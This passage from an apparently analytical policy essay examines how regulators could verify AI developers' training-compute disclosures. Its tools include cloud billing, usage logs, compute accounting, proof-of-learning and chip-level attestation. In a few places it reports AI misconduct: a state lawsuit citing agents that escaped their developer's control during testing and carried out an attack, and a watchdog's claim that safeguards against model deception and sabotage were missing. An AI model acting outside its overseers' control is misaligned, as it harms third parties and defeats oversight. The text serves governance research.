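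These documents could be enough for a fine without a cloud bill. They cover the size of the run and the company's state of mind, and a reasonable error in the calculation would not change the result. The Commission can test whether they are genuine by demanding the same log from the developer. If the two copies match, the developer can hardly call the engineer's version a forgery. If the developer denies that the log exists, investigators can look for traces of it in other files, and a proven lie would be a separate violation. But both copies come from the developer, so a rule requiring corroboration from third-party records would block the fine.

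Now suppose the engineer has no documents and remembers only that "about 10,000 chips" ran "for a month or two". Sixty days at 40 per cent utilisation gives the same 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but 30 days at 30 per cent gives 7.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Even an honest engineer may therefore be unable to establish a violation. If the engineer has just lost a job or hopes for a large award, the developer will also question the motive. Such a statement justifies requesting the logs but is weak grounds for a fine.

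### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own safety framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that risk level, and that the company had apparently released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

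OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no sign of this ability, but it had also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. The dispute therefore depended on the meaning of a sentence in the framework and on OpenAI's judgement about its own model. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

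In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the statute at least three times that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had promised to assign each new model a tier in every category, but had published none for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied and pointed to assessments under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

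Neither allegation has led to a publicly reported penalty under SB 53. Both show how self-reporting, at its best, can help find possible violations, because a small non-profit could build a case without a whistleblower or supplier by comparing a company's promises with its later publications. The group could not do this for a hidden training run, because there would be no publication about the run to compare with the promises.

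California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The state also wants the court to prohibit unsafe testing and order the surrender of any profits from it.

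The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on OpenAI's own statements. It contrasts the company's public assurances about secure, closely monitored testing with what happened, and cites the company's admission to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If the written-record argument is right, this is how a company will be exposed.

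The complaint also illustrates how much a company can hold back. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta's office has asked "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward. OpenAI disputes this, saying in a statement in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that it had engaged constructively with the office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

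OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A company cannot report what it has not noticed, but this is less of a problem for training runs than for accidents, because training runs need a budget and a plan.

### Reports that are hard to prove false

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was difficult partly because OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking. SB 53 lets developers choose much of the content of their safety frameworks, so an investigator must establish what a company promised before showing that it broke the promise. A compute figure is easier to check, but the EU lets developers choose how to estimate it. Charnock and colleagues recommend research into standard templates for reports on internal models. For training compute, a template could prescribe the formula, the stages of training to include and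 the logs to keep.

Standard forms would not guarantee accurate reports. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examine laws that make developers describe their training data, including a Californian law that requires only high-level summaries. They describe an "enforcement gap" between the disclosures a law requires and the means of ensuring their accuracy. Outsiders with only the finished model can rarely reconstruct its training data and cannot tell whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues think that pressure to check developers' claims may have to come from data workers or vendors who know that a report is wrong.

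They also separate two checks that apply equally well to training runs: whether the developer really used the data it disclosed, and whether it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder to check without knowing what to look for. Similarly, even perfect logs of a declared run contain no evidence of a run the developer never declared.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reject reliance on companies "checking their own homework". They want independent auditors to interview staff and see confidential material such as training processes and compute allocation records. An auditor with that access could notice chips that ran for two months on no declared project. But auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of the proposal's four levels of assurance, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet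 feasible. Until they are, auditors still depend partly on the records the developer chooses to show them.

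## The case for requiring records from cloud providers and chip suppliers

A developer can choose which of its own records to show an auditor, but it does not control what its cloud provider bills or what a chip maker invoices. Some researchers therefore want the law to make these companies keep records on their largest customers and share some of those records with the government, to help regulators find and check training runs. These researchers do not propose a corroboration rule, under which a developer would escape a penalty if no such record existed. Whether that rule makes sense depends partly on how much the records can prove.

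### Many chips, few sellers

Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, co-wrote most of the papers that developed this idea in 2023 and 2024. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud providers identify customers who use very large amounts of compute. The scheme was modelled on the "know-your-customer" rules that oblige banks to establish who their clients are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed further tasks for providers, such as keeping records of use, checking what customers say about their work and cutting off those who break the rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and others, 2024) made the wider case for regulating AI through its hardware.

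Training a model near the frontier takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips connected by a fast network, and only a few companies sell or rent chips in such quantities. These companies already keep records for their own purposes. Cloud providers charge for chips by the hour, so they can convert a bill into a rough FLOP total without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues think customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter this billing information. If regulators required these records, a developer that wanted to hide a run would also have to mislead its provider or get the provider's help.

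Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would establish a large customer's legal identity, directors and ultimate owners, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had said it would run a finished model but appeared to be training one. The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggested starting with customers that used as much compute as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of companies.

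Heim and colleagues describe how providers could support a duty to disclose training runs. A developer would tell its provider how it had used the chips, for example to train several small models instead of one large one. The provider would compare this with its own measurements and flag any mismatch. In a stricter version, the provider would not supply enough chips for a run above the threshold until it had proof that the developer had notified the government. That would stop some undeclared runs from starting, which is better for the regulator than punishing the developers two years later. A false declaration to the provider would also be evidence of intent.

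Heim and colleagues suggest limiting what the government receives. Providers could keep the detailed records and release them for an investigation or court case, or report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would limit the exposure of business secrets and reduce conflicts with privacy law.

Banking also shows that a duty to keep records needs its own penalty. American banks had to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the rule until 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty that year. A cloud provider has even less reason than a bank to volunteer information, because one developer may account for a large share of its revenue.

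The Commerce Department's unfinished rule of January 2024 would have applied part of this scheme, but only to foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to American developers, whose reports to the government nobody would otherwise have checked.

### The audit proposal of September 2026

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn the idea into a procedure. They wrote it for American export controls, not for disclosure laws. If the United States let a foreign cloud provider buy advanced chips on condition that it sold only a limited amount of compute to certain customers, someone would have to check that it kept to the limit. The same calculation could reveal a customer that had used enough compute for an undeclared training run. Their "compute provisioning audit" has four steps:

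1. The provider collects its allocation logs, which show which chips it assigned to which customer, and its billing or usage records. It links them to each customer's identification number and adds measurements of utilisation or power draw where it has them.
2. It calculates how much compute each customer used. If it cannot measure utilisation, it applies a standard assumption or estimates the compute from power consumption.
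3. It adds up all of the customer's jobs for the period and compares the result with the chip-hours on the bills.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, or to an accredited auditor, along with the supporting records.

The formula in the second step is:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use

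The provider thus does all the arithmetic, and the Bureau or the auditor reviews the result. The comparison in the third step will expose a forgotten job or a calculation error, but not a provider that leaves the same chip-hours out of both its logs and its bills. To catch that, somebody would have to inspect the original records occasionally. The auditors would need accreditation from the Bureau, which has no system for granting it. The Bureau is also short of money and modern technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully cover the shortfall.

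They rate the audit's effectiveness as medium and call it relatively invasive, so they would limit it to customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter, in countries where the risk of forbidden uses is high. They chose methods that the government could introduce within about a year, but the legal basis is incomplete. In July 2026, American export rules did not directly cover cloud access to chips. The Bureau could attach conditions to chip export licences, and a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let it regulate remote access when national security or foreign policy is at stake.

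A disclosure law would need a different timetable. If a developer finished a run in January, the provider might not report the compute until July, months after the EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. A run from mid-May to mid-August would be split between two reports, and the regulator would have to add the amounts together. The audit could therefore supply evidence for a penalty but not replace the developer's own notice.

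The report would also total compute by customer rather than by model. A customer that trained three models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would appear with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, even though the law did not require it to report any of the three. If a run were divided among several providers, none of them would have a complete record, which is why Avellar and Grunewald, like the earlier papers, propose that providers share information. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

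### What a bill for 4,000 chips proves

Suppose a cloud provider's bill shows that a developer rented 4,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so if the chips had run at full speed throughout, they would have performed 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Real training runs are slower, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 30 per cent utilisation, the total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. At 40 per cent, it is 1.24 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The bill is the same in both cases, so it can establish the maximum compute the developer could have used, but not whether the run crossed the threshold for notifying the Commission.

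Utilisation varies enough to determine whether the run exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent utilisation. For these 4,000 chips, that range gives a total of between 6.2 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The total passes 10^25 at about 32 per cent, close to the middle of what engineers would consider normal.

The bill is much more informative when the number of chips is very small or very large. In a 90-day run on fewer than about 2,100 such chips, total compute would stay below the EU threshold even at 60 per cent utilisation. With more than about 6,500, it would exceed the threshold even at 20 per cent, provided that all the chips worked on the same model. Between these numbers, the regulator also needs to know the utilisation. The bill can therefore be enough to clear a small developer, and it can make a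 large developer's denial hard to believe.

The peak speed is also uncertain, because a chip works faster when it stores numbers with fewer digits, and the bill does not show which format the developer used. According to Erben and colleagues, using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers about doubles the speed. If the 4,000 chips used 8-bit numbers, the ceiling would rise to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run would be above the threshold even at 30 per cent utilisation. When a run mixes formats and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format. This may overstate the total, which is acceptable for deciding which models to examine but less so for imposing a fine.

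Published estimates depend heavily on these choices. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations, the Californian threshold, would take around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives about 38,000 chips, so they evidently assumed a slower chip or allowed for losses elsewhere.

Measuring utilisation lets a provider narrow the estimate of how many operations its chips performed. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and some providers already collect this data. The measurement needs care because a chip can be busy all day and still perform only 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum number of operations. Even an accurate count is only an upper limit for any one model, since the chips may have performed some of the operations for other work.

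The 30 per cent margin in the Commission's guidelines is narrower than this uncertainty. If the developer in the example reported 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin would extend to about 1.21 × 10^25. The provider's estimate at 40 per cent utilisation is 1.24 × 10^25, so a difference of ten percentage points in the assumed utilisation is enough to put the developer outside the margin. The Commission could hardly fine the developer on that basis without evidence of the actual utilisation.

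Regulators can also compare an estimate based on chips with one based on the model's parameters and training data. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree but can differ by a factor of two. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible, and so as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. A developer that reported a third of its true compute would pass that test. Outside records used this way can catch extreme misreporting, but they will rarely settle a dispute close to the threshold.

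### Telling training from other work

The chips that train a model can also run it for customers, simulate the weather or render films. If the developer in the example claims that it used its 4,000 chips to serve users during the 90 days, the regulator needs evidence of what the chips were doing.

Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to be recognisable because they occupy an unusually large number of chips at a fairly constant load, the chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet. A service for the public would normally have more outside traffic, and its load would rise and fall with demand. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers indicated that they and their competitors often already collected such measurements to improve their services.

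Heim and colleagues take their accuracy figure from a test with a different purpose. Researchers trained software to recognise which of ten kinds of model a job involved, using the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds hardware measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. The software was right 95 per cent of the time. Studies of other high-performance computing reached similar accuracy, some using only data on power draw. The Supercloud test shows that hardware measurements reveal a good deal about the work, but it did not measure how often software mistakes other work for training, the error that could lead to an unjust accusation.

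The results might also be worse in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than those of real customers, and they used few types and sizes of cluster. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

Suppose a provider examines 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs that the developer should have disclosed, and its software correctly classifies 95 per cent of the undisclosed runs and 95 per cent of the other jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the undisclosed runs, but also about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so about five in six flags will be wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a flag only leads the provider to ask a question, but indefensible if the flag is the main evidence for a fine.

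Newer training methods make it harder to distinguish training from use. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers, and the developer uses scores for those answers to adjust its parameters. While the model is producing answers, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. Erben and colleagues describe training and use as becoming harder to tell apart in general. Software trained to recognise the training runs of 2022 would need regular updates, and providers would need to know how the methods had changed.

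For these reasons, Heim and colleagues combine automatic classification with a statement from the customer and a follow-up inquiry when the two disagree. In a penalty case, a contradiction between the statement and the logs may be more useful evidence than the classification itself. If a developer told its provider that it was serving users, but the logs show a constant load and almost no outside traffic for three months, the developer needs to explain the discrepancy.

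### Invoices, logs, power data and satellite images

Most of these records are evidence of different facts, so having many of them does not necessarily strengthen a case. An invoice and a satellite image may both confirm that a developer has a large data centre, but neither has information about a particular training run.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier's invoice | How many chips of which type the buyer acquired | Whether the buyer kept them and what anyone computed with them |
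| Cloud provider's bill | Which customer had how many chips, for how long, and therefore the most compute it could have used | Utilisation, the number of separate runs and their purpose |
| Cloud provider's usage logs | How hard the chips worked, which of them exchanged data and whether the pattern resembled training | Whether the work contributed to the finished model and what the developer's managers knew |
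| Power data | When machines were busy and roughly how hard they worked | The exact compute and, if the meter covers a whole site, the customer and the job |
| Satellite images | The existence and approximate size of a data centre | The chips inside, their users and the size of any run |

Usage logs are the strongest evidence of the five, and only they come close to proving a compute figure. They are also the bulkiest and most commercially sensitive. According to Erben and colleagues, a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so a complete log for each chip would be hard to use. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips in use, their utilisation and the total running time. An auditor could still ask for a sample of the detailed logs to check the averages.

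Supplier invoices are simpler but give less direct evidence of a training run. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them and others through server manufacturers and distributors, who may pass them to smaller resellers. Its invoice may therefore name a distributor instead of the developer. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip through this network and propose tracing a random sample. They also warn that companies can forge documents.

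Physical inspection does not always catch forgery. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number labels to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that machines work and examine the labels for tampering. A buyer hiding a training run has less need for such tricks, because it can admit to owning the chips and lie only about their use.

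A regulator can use power data to check a developer's or provider's account of when the chips were working. A chip draws more power when it is busy, but not in strict proportion to the operations it performs, so engineers have to calibrate estimates of the number of operations for each type of machine. The location of the meter also matters. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 4,000 of them need up to 2.8 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. In a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, the electricity company would see the run as a change of about 3 per cent, while the operator's meters on individual racks would show it clearly.

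Satellite images are useful mainly for finding undeclared sites. Erben and colleagues mention them, along with remote sensing and energy tracking, as ways to detect hidden computing clusters. Because such monitoring is intrusive, they would reserve it for high-risk companies suspected of persistent false reporting. An image cannot show whether a run used 9 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or whether any training took place.

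Governments could also require owners to register their large clusters, as President Biden's revoked executive order would have done. The order applied to clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. The 4,000 chips in the example reach 4 × 10^18, one twenty-fifth of that. They could still cross the EU's training threshold in under three months, so a register meant to support the EU rule would need to include much smaller clusters.

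### What outsiders could learn about DeepSeek

A dispute about the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows these limits in practice. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that performed about as well as much more expensive American models. Many people did not believe the figure. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation.

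Outsiders could check whether DeepSeek's figures were consistent. The company had released the model, so anyone could count its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

At the H800's 16-bit speed, the reported chip-hours give a ceiling of about 10^25 FLOP. Measured against that ceiling, utilisation would be about 33 per cent, which is normal. But DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, and measured against the chip's higher 8-bit speed, utilisation was only about 16 per cent. This is low but not absurd for a new technique, so the account is plausible and the two methods of estimation support each other.

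They do not prove it, because all the important inputs except the parameters came from DeepSeek. Nobody outside the company could count the training tokens or confirm the chip-hours.

The estimate of 50,000 chips did not contradict DeepSeek's account either, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. DeepSeek had also stated that its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments. Much of the argument compared the cost of one run with the resources of the whole company, and both numbers could be right. A full set of Nvidia's invoices might have shown how many chips DeepSeek had, but not how many it used for V3.

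In a *Nature* article in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 had taken about 147,000 H800 chip-hours, worth $294,000. That is about 5 per cent of the combined chip-hours for training V3 and turning it into R1. Earlier in 2025, Erben and colleagues, relying on an outside estimate, had put this later training at about 20 per cent of R1's compute. Either the outside estimate was too high or DeepSeek's figure omits some of the work, and the published numbers are not enough to determine which.

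A regulator could answer the question with independent usage logs, but DeepSeek reportedly runs its own data centres in China, so no independent cloud provider would have a bill for the run. A European or American regulator also could not easily compel anyone to produce the logs. Both problems are common among large developers.

### Developers that are their own cloud provider

Some developers, including Meta and xAI, have their own data centres. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train its Llama 3.1 model, and xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. When such a company trains a model on its own machines, no cloud provider bills it for the work, so a regulator has no bill to use as independent evidence.

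Heim and colleagues anticipated this and would apply the same duties to any company with enough computing power, even if it used that power only internally. This would ensure that somebody recorded the run, and the team that operates the data centre might keep more reliable logs than the team that trains the model. Their records can expose a careless mistake or a lie told by only one team, and they can be persuasive evidence. But because both teams work for the same management, the records do not come from a third party and would not satisfy a strict corroboration rule.

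The remaining record, the chip supplier's invoice, has little value as evidence against a developer with 100,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough for 31 training runs at the EU threshold. Everyone already knows that such a developer could train a model above the threshold. The invoice cannot show that it trained one without reporting it, unless someone also accounts for what all the other chips were doing.

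Other developers rent chips from their own investors. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships, because both companies profit if the developer makes rapid progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Regulators could make compliance a condition of a provider's operating licence or of its access to advanced chips.

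A cloud provider's bill still has value as evidence when the provider has invested in the developer. Microsoft and Amazon are listed companies with audited accounts, and hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in cloud revenue would require falsifying many documents besides the bill. The greater danger is that the provider delays, interprets its records in the developer's favor or never looks for a violation. A regulator can reduce that danger with deadlines and spot checks.

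A corroboration rule would have to define independence precisely. A law that accepted bills only from providers with no stake in the developer could exclude the best available record of an Anthropic run on Amazon's chips. But if bills from any separate legal entity were acceptable, a developer could move its data centres into a subsidiary, whose bills would then count as independent records. A limit on ownership would be a middle option, but it would not cover a provider that owns no shares in the developer and depends on it for most of its income.

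### Records in other countries

About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. Even if the EU gave the Commission power to demand bills and logs from cloud providers, the Commission would often need them from a company in another country, about a training run that took place there. It would then have to enforce EU law abroad or get help from that country's government, most often the US government.

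The United States has dealt with part of the same problem in criminal investigations. Under its CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can obtain data that American providers store in other countries, because the providers themselves are under American jurisdiction. The EU has some similar leverage over the large American providers, since they do business in Europe, but much less over a provider that operates only in Asia or the Middle East.

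Heim and colleagues suggest that allied countries agree on how to divide the work. An American provider with a French customer, for example, could report to the French authorities, which would share some of the information with Washington. A broader system could resemble the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Countries that want to attract data centres would have a reason to stay out. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility of selling the most advanced chips only to countries that take part, but warn that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only as long as the United States and its allies stayed ahead in chip technology.

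An international system would take years to build. In the meantime, Erben and colleagues think the EU could encourage developers to voluntarily request records from their cloud providers as proof of compliance. Because developers would be requesting their own data, providers would have fewer concerns about confidentiality, and no foreign court order would be needed. A developer that had reported its compute correctly could obtain a certificate at little cost. However, a developer that had hidden a run would not request a certificate, and the Commission could not penalise it for that while the scheme remained voluntary.

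## The case for making the developer prove compliance

A developer that has hidden a training run has no reason to volunteer its cloud provider's records. A regulator could change that by requiring the company that controls the chips to show that they were not used for an undeclared run, and by counting any unexplained gap in its account against the company. Supporters of this approach point out that the developer, or the operator of its data centre, holds nearly all the evidence. If gaps have no consequences, a developer with something to hide benefits from keeping poor records.

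Most people who make this case are designing international limits on AI training. An American inspector cannot subpoena a Chinese data centre, so the country under inspection has to supply the proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows its terms from computer security. A "prover", which may be a government or a company, tries to demonstrate its compliance to a "verifier". If the prover refuses to cooperate, the verifier could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

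*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that many of its methods would also work for regulating companies. It recommends separate research on that case, because a company has fewer means of cheating than a state. Both reports leave out enforcement, so neither proposes a rule that would let a court fine a company for a gap it could not explain. Anyone who wants such a rule in EU or Californian law must argue for it separately.

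### Compute accounting

Inspectors would look for gaps between the computing capacity that existed and the uses declared for it, a method called compute accounting. Chips are easier to account for than electricity or algorithms, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, while electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. An inspector wants to know whether the chips could have performed an undeclared training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, within 90 days.

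1. The inspector counts the chips, including idle and broken ones.
2. The inspector multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period to find their capacity.
3. From this total, the inspector subtracts the declared uses, but only those that the developer has been able to prove.
4. The inspector works out whether the remaining chip-hours would have been enough for an undeclared run.

| Item | Million chip-hours |
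|---|---|
| Capacity of 10,000 chips over 90 days | 21.6 |
| Answering customers' questions, verified | −9.5 |
| A declared training run of 10^25 FLOP, verified | −6.9 |
| Repairs and idle time, verified | −1.2 |
| Remainder | 4.0 |

To be safe, the inspector assumes that a hidden run would have achieved a high utilisation of 60 per cent. At that rate, 4.0 million chip-hours produce about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so the developer passes the check. If the developer could not prove that customers used one million of the chip-hours it declared for them, the remainder would grow to 5.0 million, enough for 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would then have to explain the gap, although the gap would not show that a hidden run took place.

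The method gets harder to apply as companies grow, because a run at the threshold uses a smaller share of their chip-hours. A developer with 10,000 chips could conceal a run of 10^25 FLOP only if about 21 per cent of its chip-hours were unexplained. For a developer with 100,000 chips, the figure is only about 2 per cent. Inspectors also have to carry unexplained chip-hours forward from one quarter to the next, because two quarters with 4.0 million each would together be enough for a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

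The account covers only the chips the inspector knows about. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so strict accounts for known data centres achieve little if hidden ones are easy to operate. A cheat could also split a violation between known and hidden chips so that neither part is large enough to attract attention. The report suggests halving the amount each check tolerates, so that two small violations cannot add up to a large one.

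### When chips repeat their work

An inspector could count the operations the chips performed, rather than chip-hours, and subtract the compute declared for each job. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that chips may perform the same operations more than once. Suppose the developer declared a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The extra 5 × 10^24 might be hidden training, or the chips might have repeated some calculations to save memory.

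Training on a piece of text has two stages. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and in the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all would take a lot of memory, so engineers often have the chips delete many of them and recalculate them later.

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token consists of two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total to eight, an increase of a third. That would explain 1.33 × 10^25 operations in the example. The developer would need another explanation for the remaining 1.7 × 10^24, such as repeating parts of the training after hardware failures.

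An inspector who ignored these repetitions could accuse an honest company, because the 5 × 10^24 unexplained operations and the 8.6 × 10^24 that could fit in the remainder add up to 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But a dishonest developer could also use repetition as an excuse. The inspector can test this by running a sample of the declared code and counting how often it repeats its work, or by checking whether the job took more time or power than it should have.

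### How a developer could prove what its chips did

The simplest proof is a log that nobody can alter later without being detected. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the parameters and records which code, data and chips it used. It then calculates a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the log, and deposits the hash with the regulator. The regulator learns nothing about the model from the hash, but in a dispute two years later it can check whether the developer has produced the original log. The hash cannot show that the log was accurate to begin with.

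An inspector can test the log's accuracy by re-running random segments between snapshots with the declared code and data. If a segment's result does not roughly match the next snapshot, the log is inaccurate. Suppose the log has 1,000 segments and the developer invented 100 of them. An inspector who re-runs 30 at random has a chance of 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent, of picking at least one invented segment. This would use about 3 per cent of the original run's compute.

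Hengrui Jia and colleagues demonstrated this idea on small image-recognition models in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), but other researchers soon found ways to fabricate snapshots that passed. The two sides also need a computing cluster they both trust. The inspector could supply and secure the chips, while the developer controlled what information left the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

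Re-running can confirm the jobs in the log but cannot reveal one that the developer left out. Inspectors could look for signs of unlogged training on chips declared for other work by using network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers. Power sensors on the chips offer another check, although a small job could fall within their margin of error.

The chips themselves could also record how much computation a training run uses. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose enclosing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. These processors would combine their records and sign a statement that a model's training used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. Trying to open the case would erase the secret key needed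 for signing. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

Some of the technology already exists. Nvidia and other chip designers offer or plan "confidential computing", which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's data. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run confidential safety evaluations. As of April 2025, however, the versions for AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, and a large training run uses thousands. Earlier security hardware also has a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

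Another option is to make training impractical on chips that a company declared for other uses. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does. An operator could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside, so the group could serve customers but not take part efficiently in a large training run. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

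The table shows how far each method had developed in 2024 and 2025, when researchers made these assessments.

| Method | Stage of development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs | Hashes were in everyday use | A hash cannot show that the original log was true |
| Re-running samples | Tested on small models | Fabricated snapshots, and the need for a cluster both sides trust |
| Network recordings | Design | Inspectors needed suitable devices and software to analyse the recordings |
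| Signed counts | Confidential computing existed, but the tamper-proof case was a design | Protection against a skilled and determined owner |
| Slow outside connections | Design based on existing technology | Inspectors needed physical access to confirm the connections |

Until the technology is ready, inspectors can do some of this work by visiting a data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

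### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require advance approval for runs above 10^22. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

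Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove motive, but they still have to show that the development took place. Article VII puts a heavier burden on a cluster's owner. If the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance that the cluster is not being used for forbidden work, the owner must switch the chips off, even if nobody has found a violation, and inspectors must verify that they stay off.

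Each government must also register all clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. Without that rule, a developer could explain missing chips by claiming that they had failed.

The evidence needed for further action depends on the measure.

| Measure | Evidence required | Who decides |
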